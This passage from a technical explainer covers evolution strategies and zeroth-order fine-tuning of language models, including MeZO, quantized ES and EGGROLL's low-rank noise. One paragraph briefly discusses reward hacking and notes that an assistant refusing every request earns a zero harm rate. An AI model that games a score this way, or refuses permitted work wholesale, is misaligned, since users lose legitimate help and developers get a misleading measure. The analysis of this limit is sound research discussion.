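Normalizing the scores also makes every step almost the same length. For a typical model weight, the average of 30 noise values, each multiplied by its z-score, has a standard deviation of about 1/√30, or 0.18. Multiplying by α gives a change of about 0.00009 per step, less than a tenth of the perturbation. The step is just as long when the scores are mostly noise, which causes trouble in small populations. If all the scores are identical, their standard deviation is zero, and the program has to skip the step or add a small constant to the denominator.

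Over 500 steps in independent random directions, a weight would drift by about 0.002, or twice σ. Qiu and colleagues found that for most models trained on Countdown, the weight changes were very close in size to those of such a random walk, even though accuracy had improved greatly. Any useful change must therefore have been small in each weight and added up across a great many weights.

To test the core method on its own, they left out antithetic pairs, ranks and Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. With the same 30 evaluations, antithetic pairs would test only 15 directions, but they would cancel the effect of curvature exactly. Subtracting the population mean removes much of that effect if the curvature is spread over many weights, because it then lowers every perturbed model's score by about the same amount.

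The code also departs from the derivation by restarting the random number generator with the same seed at every layer, so different layers receive partly the same noise. In preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant difference from fully independent noise. The three-weight example suggests why the shared noise is tolerable. If the first two weights always received the same noise, ES would estimate the slope for each as their combined slope, 2 − 1 = 1. The second weight would then move the wrong way, but the two changes together would still raise the score.

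### The average and the model at its center

ES improves the average score of the perturbed models, but the developer deploys the unperturbed model at the center, which can score much worse. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with several artificial two-variable objectives, including a hill with a hole at the summit where the score is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole. The center had the lowest possible score there, but enough perturbed points landed on the high ring around the hole to give that position the best average. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did.

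A large σ also failed on a ridge that narrowed as it rose. With σ = 0.12, ES stopped partway because too many perturbed points fell off the sides, while gradient ascent followed the ridge to its end. A large σ helped when small peaks lay on the way to a higher one. ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them and reached the highest area, but with σ = 0.002 it got stuck on the first. With σ = 0.18, it could cross a gap where the score was zero, but did so only when there was higher ground on the far side. Gradient ascent with momentum, which keeps moving in the direction of its earlier steps, crossed the gap too, but it also ran over a cliff with nothing beyond it.

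Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES still favors robust settings in a larger problem, a simulated humanoid controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. They compared ES with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best perturbed networks and discards the rest. All three had reached a similar score of about 6,000. The researchers perturbed ten networks from each method 1,000 times each, with σ = 0.02, and divided each network's median perturbed score by its unperturbed score. By this measure, the ES networks were significantly more robust than the others.

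The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it also perturbs weights during training. Its networks were still less robust than those trained with TRPO, which does not perturb weights, even when the test used the smaller perturbations from the genetic algorithm's training. Perturbing weights is therefore not enough to produce robustness, and the averaging in ES is the likely cause of its networks' robustness. However, the ES networks were tested with the same size of noise used in their training. The test confirms that ES achieves its own objective, but Lehman and colleagues leave open whether its networks also cope better with other disturbances, such as changes in their surroundings.

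J can differ noticeably from R even when σ is only 0.001, because the number of weights matters as well. In a model with 7 billion weights, the length of the perturbation is σ × √d, or about 84. To a first approximation, J differs from R by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along all the weights, and a sum of 7 billion small curvatures can be large. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES gave them more consistent results than reinforcement learning because it smooths a jagged objective, but they present this as a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

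They also argue that averaging protects against reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, because slightly perturbed copies of a hacked model usually score poorly. This can only apply to hacks that fail under small perturbations. An assistant that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, and so do slightly perturbed copies of it, so averaging does not steer ES away from that policy.

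A developer can measure the gap between J and R by scoring the unperturbed model alongside the population, which requires one more cohort. If the gap is large, reducing σ narrows it but also shrinks the differences between the perturbed models' scores. Lehman and colleagues note that the humanoid task all but required a fairly large σ, because randomness in the task could have masked the effects of smaller perturbations. Randomness in an assistant's measured harm rate could mask them in the same way.

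## Fine-tuning within the memory of inference

Regenerating noise from a seed instead of storing it also makes it possible to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task) on hardware with just enough memory to run it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer. Most later work on ZO fine-tuning builds on it.

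### What fills memory during training

Inference, which means running a model without changing it, needs memory mainly for the weights. Backpropagation must also store the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the derivative of each operation depends on its inputs. Activations take more memory as the text gets longer. Backpropagation then produces a gradient with one entry per weight. Adam adds two running averages per weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which together are twice the size of the model.

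For a model with 13 billion weights, stored at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, the memory adds up as follows:

| | Backpropagation with Adam | MeZO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 52 GB | 52 GB |
| Gradient | 52 GB | not stored |
| Optimizer state | 104 GB | none |
| Total before activations | 208 GB | 52 GB |
| Measured peak | 245 GB | 64 GB |

The last row comes from *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, on batches of four examples averaging 400 tokens. The model's weights take only 26 GB at 16 bits each, and Seung, Lee and Ko measured a peak of 32.9 GB for MeZO on the same model in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025).

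Adapters are the usual way to save memory while keeping backpropagation. The developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and prefix tuning learns extra vectors that the layers process along with the text. In a 66-billion-weight model, LoRA trains 19 million weights, whose gradient and optimizer state would fit in about 0.23 GB. The activations still have to be stored, because the adapters are spread through the network and backpropagation has to pass through all of it to reach them.

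### How MeZO works

MeZO estimates the slope from one antithetic pair per step, so in ES terms its population is N = 2. It minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a score, so the sign of the update is reversed.

```
for each training step:
    pick a batch of examples and a random seed
    add_noise(+σ, seed)
    loss_plus = loss of the model on the batch
    add_noise(−2σ, seed)
    loss_minus = loss of the model on the same batch
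    add_noise(+σ, seed)              # back to the original weights
    g = (loss_plus − loss_minus) / (2σ)
    add_noise(−α × g, seed)          # the update

add_noise(c, seed):
    restart the random number generator from seed
    for each weight θ:
        θ = θ + c × (next normal random number)
```

Suppose one weight is 0.5, its random number is 1.2, and σ is 0.001. The weight moves to 0.5012, then to 0.4988, then back to 0.5. If the losses at the first two values are 2.301 and 2.299, g is 1, and a learning rate of 0.000001 lowers the weight by 0.0000012. The update to every other weight uses the same g and that weight's own random number. The program changes the weights in place and generates the same noise four times, so it never holds a second copy of the model or a full list of the noise. To save time, in practice it perturbs a whole weight matrix at once, which takes temporary memory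 the size of the largest matrix, or 0.86 GB for a 66-billion-weight model.

The seed and the single number g fully describe a step. Anyone with the original model can therefore rebuild the fine-tuned one by replaying the updates, without the training data or any forward passes. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a record of 20,000 steps on the 66-billion-weight model takes less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA adapter.

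### The original experiments

Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, and on OPT models with 13, 30 and 66 billion. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. For OPT-13B, they used 11 tasks with 1,000 training examples each, and ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and Adam for 625. The best of three MeZO variants (all weights, LoRA or prefix) beat Adam or came within one percentage point of it on seven tasks, and trailed it by 3 to 14 points on the other four. Choosing the best of three favors MeZO slightly, since the variant that trains all the weights beat Adam or came within one point of it on six tasks.

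Malladi and colleagues found that training OPT-13B with Adam took 12 times the memory of inference, and prefix tuning with backpropagation took 6 times, while MeZO took no more than inference. A single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory could train a 30-billion-weight model with MeZO, but only a 2.7-billion-weight model with Adam or a 6.7-billion-weight model with prefix tuning. The 12-fold ratio for Adam is close to the best case for MeZO. Figures from Zhang and colleagues for the same model and task give a ratio of 3.8. The ratio depends on numerical precision, batch size and software, and Malladi and colleagues did not use the standard methods for reducing the memory of backpropagation.

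MeZO also depended heavily on how the task was worded. A prompt such as "It was" followed by "terrible" or "great" turns sentiment classification into next-word prediction, which the model was pretrained to do. With prompts and a small training budget, RoBERTa-large reached 89.6% on a two-way sentiment task. Without prompts it reached 51.9%, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. On one task, removing the prompt lowered their ZO method's score by 10.2 points and ordinary gradient descent's by 0.1, but on another, gradient descent lost slightly more than the ZO method. Malladi and colleagues argue that a well-prompted, pretrained model has a loss with low effective rank, so the number of weights matters much less than older theory suggests.

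The experiment most relevant to aggregate outcomes used accuracy and F1 directly as training objectives. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and F1 on the question-answering task measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Neither has a usable gradient, so models are usually trained on cross-entropy instead, a supervised loss that is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

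| Task | No training | MeZO on cross-entropy | MeZO on accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 79.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 35.5 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 50.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Topic of a question | 32.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| Question answering (F1) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 |

Training on the metric always helped, but never as much as training on cross-entropy, even when the models were judged on that same metric. A likely reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer flips from wrong to right or back. Two slightly different models will often get the same answers right in a batch, in which case g is zero and the step is wasted. Cross-entropy changes with even small shifts in the model's confidence.

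The experiment shows that MeZO can optimize a non-differentiable score. But both metrics are averages over examples, so the experiment doesn't test an outcome that can't be broken down into scores for individual responses.

### Memory per step and total computation

A MeZO step takes less computation than a backpropagation step, but MeZO needs many more steps. With the schedules Malladi and colleagues used, MeZO makes 40,000 forward passes and Adam takes 625 steps. If a backpropagation step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, Adam's steps are equivalent to 1,875 forward passes. At equal batch sizes, MeZO therefore does about 21 times as much computation.

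Malladi and colleagues nevertheless report that MeZO used half as many GPU-hours as Adam on a 30-billion-weight model. Each MeZO step was 7.74 times faster, but MeZO took 32 times as many steps, so its run lasted about four times as long on an eighth of the GPUs. But the two forward passes in a MeZO step should be only about 1.5 times faster than one backpropagation step. The rest of the speedup probably came from not having to coordinate eight GPUs. Malladi and colleagues warn that the saving depends heavily on the implementation.

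The timings from Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, favor Adam. On OPT-13B, a MeZO step took 11.1 seconds on one GPU and an Adam step took 19.4 seconds on four. A 20,000-step MeZO run would therefore take 62 hours on its one GPU, while a 625-step Adam run would take 3.4 hours on four, or 13 GPU-hours. This makes MeZO a poor choice for anyone who can rent four GPUs, although it is the only option for someone with a single GPU.

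Training adapters with backpropagation is often the better choice, because it removes most of the memory overhead and keeps the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues compared optimizers for training LoRA adapters on four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. On COPA, a fairly easy test of cause and effect, ZO methods did as well as Adam. On WinoGrande, a harder test of commonsense reasoning, Adam beat the best ZO method by 4.4 to 7.4 points on every model. A developer can also reduce activation memory by checkpointing, storing only some activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass. One common scheme reduces this memory to roughly its square root and adds about one extra forward pass, which is far less computation than 20,000 MeZO steps.

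The case for ZO fine-tuning is strongest when even adapter training with gradient checkpointing doesn't fit in memory, when the texts are very long, or when the hardware can only run inference. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent began to use more memory once texts passed about 700 tokens, while MeZO's memory use stayed level. ZO methods are also useful when the score isn't differentiable, but then the alternative to them is reinforcement learning, not supervised training.

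### Attempts to improve on MeZO

MeZO's main weakness is that it learns the slope along only one random direction per step. Zhang and colleagues tested the forward gradient, a method that computes that slope exactly instead of estimating it from two losses. On WinoGrande, the exact slope improved accuracy by at most 1.4 points over MeZO, and on two of the four models it made no difference. The two-loss estimate was already accurate enough, and the limitation was the random direction. Averaging over more directions per step improves the estimate but takes more forward passes. With the total fixed at 10,000 passes, Malladi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using 4 or 16 directions instead of one. They did find that measuring the loss twice per step works better than measuring it once. With the same number of forward passes, MeZO reached 92.7% on the question-topic task, while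 a one-measurement method reached 73.0%.

Many later methods therefore try to choose better directions. The next table shows results from Seung and colleagues, who tested six optimizers on LLaMA-3-8B, Meta's open model, with 16-bit weights. The last two columns show what each optimizer needed to reach 65% accuracy on one of the tasks.

| Method | Peak memory | Mean accuracy, four tasks | Forward passes | Hours |
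|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 18.4 GB | 63.6% | 5,736 | 0.80 |
| MeZO-Adam | 46.2 GB | 62.1% | 6,894 | 0.96 |
| MeZO-SVRG | 44.3 GB | 61.4% | 3,216 | 0.53 |
| LOZO | 17.4 GB | 62.6% | 3,198 | 0.15 |
| HiZOO | 36.5 GB | 61.8% | 4,356 | 0.76 |
| LOREN | 33.6 GB | 63.7% | 1,512 | 0.47 |

MeZO-SVRG periodically estimates the gradient on the full training set and uses it to correct small-batch estimates. This reduces the noise from the choice of examples but requires storing a reference copy of the weights and of the gradient estimate. It beat MeZO by 7 points on average on one model with 1.5 billion parameters but lost by 13 on another with 2.7 billion.

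LOZO, from *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024), perturbs each weight matrix by the product of two thin random matrices, much as LoRA builds its adapters. This requires far fewer random numbers, which probably explains much of its speed. HiZOO uses an extra forward pass to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each weight, then takes smaller steps where the curvature is high.

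LOREN, the method of Seung and colleagues, learns the shape of the distribution of perturbations, as natural evolution strategies did. Instead of a full covariance matrix, it learns one vector for each weight matrix, with one number per column. The vector represents one direction of high curvature, shared by all the rows, along which the perturbations should be smaller. LOREN scores six perturbed models per step and compares each with the mean of the other five. Most of its extra memory is probably momentum (a running average of past updates), which takes 16 GB for 8 billion weights.

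LOREN reached the target with about a quarter of MeZO's forward passes. But the final accuracies are much closer, and results on single tasks varied by up to 4.4 points between repeated runs, so the table doesn't show that any method ends up more accurate than MeZO on this model. Seung and colleagues also left out the prompts that MeZO relies on, to make the differences between optimizers easier to see.

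Researchers still disagree about whether Adam helps. Zhang and colleagues found it the most effective ZO optimizer on a simple sentiment task, but on OPT-13B it used 158 GB of memory, more than gradient descent with backpropagation (148 GB). *AdaMeZO* (2026) avoids storing Adam's running averages and reports reaching MeZO's final loss with about 70% fewer forward passes on three models. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2026) finds no such advantage over plain ZO updates with a well-tuned learning rate.

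The form of MeZO's estimate supports the view of Dbouk and colleagues. Adam helps by giving each weight its own step size, which is useful when true gradients are consistently large for some weights and small for others. In MeZO's estimate, every entry is a fresh random number multiplied by the same g. Over time all the weights appear to have gradients of about the same size, so Adam gives them nearly the same step size. Dbouk and colleagues therefore track a single number for the whole model, and they report matching Adam's performance with the memory of plain MeZO. A result like *AdaMeZO*'s could still arise if the adaptive step suits the task better than the learning rate chosen for MeZO.

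Other variants perturb fewer weights at once. Zhang and colleagues divided a 1.3-billion-weight model into 26 blocks and estimated the slopes for one block at a time. The model scored 93.7% on a sentiment task, compared with 91.3% using 26 perturbations of the whole model. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) notes that generating noise for billions of weights and adding it to them is slow. The paper reports that concentrating on the layers that appear most sensitive makes training 1.7 to 5.1 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

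Some methods use the true gradient for part of the update. Zhang and colleagues used backpropagation for the layers nearest the output and ZO updates for the rest. With ZO updates in 12 layers of a 24-layer model, training took 20.4 GB of memory, much nearer to the 24.3 GB of full backpropagation than to the 13.2 GB of pure ZO training. Accuracy was only 0.2 points above pure ZO. Addax, another hybrid, mixes true gradients into the ZO update. ZO2 saves GPU memory by moving weights to the computer's main memory when the GPU isn't using them. FZOO is designed for speed and reportedly needs a third of MeZO's forward passes.

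By late 2026, some groups had reported results close to Adam's. *SubZero+* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts the noise to random subspaces, so each step searches far fewer dimensions. It reports consistent gains over other ZO methods on models with 1.3 to 32 billion weights, and a much smaller gap to first-order training. *StructZO* (2026) chooses its subspace from the model's activations and reports staying within 1.5% of Adam on average, on OPT models and Llama3.1-8B. However, it uses many forward passes for each estimate, so it may need more total computation than Adam to reach similar accuracy.

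### Why these results may not carry over to outcomes

Almost all of these experiments use a supervised loss, which is far less noisy than an outcome measured on generated responses. The loss is calculated from the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. MeZO evaluates both members of a pair on the same examples, so even a tiny difference between their losses is informative because, apart from rounding, it comes entirely from the weights.

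A harm rate is much harder to measure. With 1,000 conversations per model and a 1% harm rate, chance alone gives the difference between two models' scores a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. That is more than twice the improvement the developer hopes for over all of training, from 1% to 0.8%, and one random perturbation would usually change the true rate by much less. Each measurement also takes longer, because the model can process a known answer in one forward pass but needs roughly one pass per token to write its own. MeZO's 20,000 steps are therefore a poor guide to what training on a harm rate would require.

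### Training quantized models

Quantization stores each weight as a small integer, typically 4 or 8 bits, plus a scale factor shared by a group of weights. At 4 bits, 13 billion weights take 6.5 GB. Ordinary gradient-based training works poorly in this format because gradients are not defined for integer weights, and rounding erases small updates.

*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) perturbs and updates quantized weights with randomized rounding, which rounds 0.2 up to 1 a fifth of the time and down to 0 otherwise, so it is right on average. It reports results comparable to MeZO on supervised tasks, with 2.94 times less memory than quantized backpropagation on a 7-billion-weight model. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounding problem by perturbing only the scale factors, which can vary continuously.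 It reports that for 4-bit models this takes less than an eighteenth of the memory of full fine-tuning at 16 bits, and that a 13-billion-weight model fits on a single 24 GB GPU. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train the quantized weights of an 8-bit, 7-billion-weight model, but they scored each perturbed model on how closely its token probabilities matched those of the unquantized original, which is again a supervised signal.

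Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, instead score the model's generated answers on Countdown, the arithmetic task on which Qiu and colleagues had tested ES at ordinary precision. Their method, QES, carries each step's rounding error into the next. Suppose the desired update to a weight is 0.2 at every step. Simple rounding gives zero each time, so the weight never moves. QES saves the remainder, so the total rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The weight then goes up by 1, and QES carries forward −0.4. Over many steps, the weight moves at the intended average rate.

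Saving these remainders at 16 bits would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights. QES instead stores only the seeds and scores from about the last 50 steps and recalculates the remainders at each update. It multiplies the carried remainder by a factor such as 0.9 at every step so that older steps become negligible. With a factor of 0.9, a steady update of less than 0.05 per step can never build up to the 0.5 needed to change the integer, so some weak but consistent signals are still lost.

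The table shows accuracy on Countdown after 300 steps of QES, with the best settings that Xu and colleagues found for QuZO.

| Model and format | Before training | QuZO | QES | QES with stored remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, 4-bit | 3.5% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.5 billion weights, 8-bit | 4.2% | 4.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| 3 billion weights, 4-bit | 2.8% | 14.3% | 31.9% | 33.5% |
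| 3 billion weights, 8-bit | 4.5% | 15.9% | 37.4% | 33.3% |

Recalculating the remainders usually works about as well as storing them. But in a format that also stores activations at 8 bits, the 3-billion-weight model reached only 21.4% with recalculated remainders, against 31.7% with stored ones. QuZO had matched MeZO on supervised tasks but barely improved the smaller model when the score came from generated answers, so results on supervised benchmarks may not carry over. Xu and colleagues attribute QuZO's weak results to updates lost or distorted by rounding, which matter more when correct answers are rare. Countdown results are still easy to measure, because a program can check each answer immediately.

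## Scoring many perturbed models at once

MeZO scores its perturbed models one after another, which would take too long with a population of thousands. Running them side by side with ordinary ES noise uses a GPU very inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning), avoids this inefficiency by giving the noise a simpler, low-rank structure.

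### Why dense noise leaves a GPU idle

A GPU calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but moves only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 operations for every byte it moves.

Ordinary inference achieves this by processing texts in batches. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and the GPU fetches each matrix once and multiplies it by the inputs from every text in the batch. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that a batch of 324 texts is enough for a matrix 8,192 wide.

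Now suppose each text goes to a different perturbed model. Ordinary ES noise is dense, meaning every weight gets its own random number, so each model has its own version of the whole matrix. The GPU fetches each two-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition. It therefore does less than one operation per byte, however large the batch is, and more than 99% of its computing power goes unused.

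The simplest remedy is to give each perturbed model several hundred texts at once, as Qiu and colleagues did. A cohort of 1,000 simultaneous conversations would therefore keep a GPU busy even with dense noise. The waste is worst when a developer wants only a few responses from each of many perturbed models.

### Low-rank noise

Like LOZO, EGGROLL perturbs each weight matrix by the product of two thin random matrices. For a matrix W with p rows and q columns, the noise is

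E = ABᵀ / √r

A has p rows and r columns, B has q rows and r columns, and both contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The rank of the noise, r, is usually 1. In that case A and B are single columns, a and b, and every row of E is a multiple of b. Dividing by √r keeps the variance of each entry of E at 1 for any r.

For an input x, the perturbed layer calculates

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ / √r) × A(Bᵀx)

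The first term uses the unperturbed matrix, so the GPU can compute it for the whole population as one ordinary batch. Only the second term differs between models. Suppose r = 1, a = (1, −2), b = (3, 1) and x = (2, 1). Then Bᵀx is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and multiplying a by 7 gives (7, −14), which the program scales by σ and adds to Wx. Writing out the whole noise matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2), and multiplying it by x gives the same result but takes more arithmetic.

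The saving is large in a matrix of realistic size. These are the numbers for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix:

| | Dense noise | Rank-1 noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers per perturbed model | 16,777,216 | 8,192 |
| Random numbers for a population of 1,024 | 17.2 billion | 8.4 million |
| Memory for that population at 16 bits | 34.4 GB | 16.8 MB |

At this width, the correction adds only about 0.06% to the arithmetic. Inference software such as vLLM already uses the same trick to serve many LoRA adapters from one copy of a model, and Sarkar and colleagues built their Transformer experiments on it.

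Sharing the base weights would also help a developer who tests models on live users. If every matrix in a 7-billion-weight model were 4,096 by 4,096, the rank-1 noise for each perturbed model would take about 7 MB. One server could then run all 30 models in a population from a single 14 GB copy of the weights, whereas storing 30 full copies would take 420 GB.

### Why the update is not low-rank

Each perturbation has rank r, but the update is a weighted sum of all N perturbations. When the perturbations are independent, their ranks add, so the update has rank N × r, up to the limit set by the matrix's size. At rank 1, a population of 4,096 is enough for a full-rank update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. LoRA is more restrictive, because the trained change to each matrix never exceeds the adapter's rank.

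Sarkar and colleagues state that all the updates in their main experiments were full-rank. However, their listed settings for Countdown include a population of 256 at rank 1, which limits each update to rank 256. That is almost certainly less than the width of the main matrices in a 1.5-billion-weight model. This probably matters little, since each step uses fresh noise and the total change can reach full rank after a few dozen steps.

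Rank-1 noise can estimate a gradient even though just 8,192 random numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of the noise matrix. The entries are not independent, but each has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. If the objective is nearly linear over the distance of a perturbation, the average estimate depends only on those properties, so it is correct.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, for bounded scores, the difference between the average EGGROLL update and the average dense update shrinks in proportion to 1/r. This is faster than the usual 1/√r because the noise is symmetric around zero, which cancels the largest error term. A second proof explains why rank 1 can be enough. Even at a fixed rank, the difference vanishes as the number of weights grows, provided that σ shrinks fast enough and the objective is smooth enough near the current weights.

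### Exchanging only seeds and scores

A population can be spread over many machines with very little communication, because any machine can regenerate any perturbation from its seed:

1. Every worker starts with the same weights and knows every worker's seeds.
2. Each worker scores its own perturbed models and sends the scores to the others.
3. Each worker regenerates the noise for the whole population, weights it by the scores, and applies the resulting update to its own copy of the weights.

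All copies of the model stay identical, although no weights or gradients cross the network. A worker that has run 1,000 conversations sends a single number, whereas a gradient for 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits.

Sarkar and colleagues reduce the scores further for their largest populations by recording only which member of each antithetic pair did better, as +1, 0 or −1, and packing five of these results into one byte. The results for a population of 1,048,576 take about 105 KB, regardless of model size.

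The drawback is that every worker has to regenerate the noise for the whole population. With dense noise, 30 perturbed models and 7 billion weights, each worker generates 210 billion random numbers per step. Rank-1 noise reduces this about 2,000-fold for matrices 4,096 wide. The workers' copies of the weights can also diverge if their machines round sums differently, so sending the weights is sometimes easier. In the Transformer experiments, one GPU calculated the update and sent the new weights to the others over direct connections.

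### What EGGROLL has achieved

In a speed test on a linear model 8,192 wide, with a separate perturbation for every input, EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. Sarkar and colleagues report that this is over a hundred times faster than using dense noise. The noise was generated before the test, and generating it during the run lowers the speed. The hundredfold advantage would also be much smaller if each perturbed model handled many inputs at a time instead of one.

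The team first checked that low-rank noise doesn't harm learning. When training a small network from scratch on 16 control tasks and games, EGGROLL did better than dense ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two. In separate tests with several cooperating agents, it trained up to 2.4 times faster than dense ES, with similar results.

**Pretraining with integers.** Researchers used the largest populations to train a small language model from scratch with only integer arithmetic. The model has about 4.9 million weights, each stored as an 8-bit integer, and predicts text one character at a time. It is a recurrent network, so it carries a fixed-size memory from one character to the next. At each training step, the program raised or lowered a weight by one unit if the population's results favored that change strongly enough.

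The team kept the data at 16 sequences per step and increased the population from 2 to 1,048,576. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. That baseline was a Transformer with 32-bit weights, trained by plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so the two models differed in architecture and number format as well as training method. The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline.

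The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a model in a format that suits backpropagation poorly. Larger populations did far better than a population of 2, like MeZO's, with the same data. But the largest population used one independent direction for every nine weights, and the same ratio for a 7-billion-weight model would take about 750 million directions per step.

**Reasoning tasks.** Most of the fine-tuning experiments used RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. A Transformer's memory of a conversation grows as the conversation gets longer, while RWKV's stays the same size, which leaves more room to run perturbed models in parallel. On Countdown, after eight hours of training a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV model on one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL made fewer updates than GRPO (618 versus 915) but could generate more responses at once (1,024 versus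 64).

EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a 7-billion-weight RWKV model and eight GPUs. It generated 8,192 responses in parallel, compared with 256 for GRPO. Both experiments gave the two methods the same hardware and time, which is the fairest test for someone choosing between them, but using RWKV favored EGGROLL, which benefits more from parallel generation.

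On the Transformer Qwen3-4B-Base, EGGROLL only matched reinforcement learning. Both raised the average score on five math tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. EGGROLL scored higher on MATH-500, a set of competition problems (75.8% against 67.4%), and lower on MinervaMath (31.3% against 40.1%). The reinforcement-learning scores came from another group's paper, though Sarkar and colleagues matched the main settings.

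The largest model they trained was an RWKV model with 14 billion weights, which they trained for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more reliable because the team used 2024 scores to choose which version of the model to report. They did not run GRPO for comparison because Adam's optimizer state would have taken too much memory.

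**Scores for several outputs together.** Two other experiments are closer to training on aggregate outcomes, and one of them trained a 1.7-billion-weight Transformer on pass@4, which measures how often at least one of four answers is correct. Pass@4 rose and the four answers became more varied, while training on single-answer accuracy made them less varied. Sarkar and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can't easily optimize this objective, but the overlapping-sets method of Orney and colleagues optimizes it.

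The other experiment trained a 360-million-weight model of stock-market orders to sell 30 Google shares in ten steps. The score was the profit on the whole sale compared with the starting price, so the program didn't need to work out how much each order contributed. Average profit rose from about 4,700 to about 12,000 in the simulator's units. The training and the reported profits used the same fixed period of market data, so the result doesn't show that the model would do well in a new market.

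### The bias and variance of low-rank noise

Sarkar and colleagues' theory describes what happens as the rank or the number of weights becomes very large. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyzes the ranks and perturbation sizes that developers actually use. It finds that low-rank noise can bias the average update but hardly makes it noisier.

The bias is zero if the objective is quadratic, meaning that its curvature is the same everywhere. The difference between the scores of an antithetic pair then gives the exact slope along the perturbation, at any rank r and any σ. The bias appears when the curvature changes over the length of a perturbation. For small σ, the leading term of the bias is proportional to σ²/r.

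For example, suppose the objective is a smooth wave whose gradient has components 1 and 2 along two diagonal entries of a matrix. With σ = 1 and r = 1, EGGROLL reduces the first component to 1/2 and the second to 2/5, apart from a shrinkage common to both. Dense noise would only shrink them equally. EGGROLL therefore changes the direction of the average update, so that the entry with the smaller gradient gets the larger change.

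In general, the resulting updates may not climb any objective. Kaya and Hashemi construct a sum of waves over a 2 by 2 matrix in which rank-1 EGGROLL moves away from a local maximum in one direction, while rank-2 EGGROLL correctly moves towards it. The example uses σ = 1, which is large compared with the width of the waves, so it proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it occurs in language models.

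To check a real model, they perturbed 16 by 16 blocks of weights in Qwen3-0.6B and averaged 8,192 antithetic pairs. The average had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank from 1 to 8, so rank barely affected its direction. But each test perturbed only 256 weights. Perturbing a whole model at the same σ moves it much further, so the bias could be larger.

The added variance is easier to calculate. If the objective is a straight slope, the squared error of the estimate from one antithetic pair is the squared length of the gradient multiplied by

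pq + 1 + 2(p + q + 1)/r

The first two terms are the variance from dense noise, and the third is the variance added by making the noise low-rank. At width 4,096 and rank 1, the third term increases the variance by 0.098%. In a 16 by 16 block the predicted increase is 26%, and Kaya and Hashemi measured 26% in one block and 32% in another. Raising the rank does not reduce the much larger term pq, because that term comes from the number of weights.

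Training runs support the use of rank 1. Across Countdown and GSM8K, rank 8 gave no consistent improvement and made each step 12 to 25% slower. The choice of σ mattered far more. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70 to 100% on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Kaya and Hashemi also tried to cancel the bias by combining estimates at two ranks, but this at least doubled the total error because it split the evaluations between two estimates and amplified their noise.

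### One evaluation per direction

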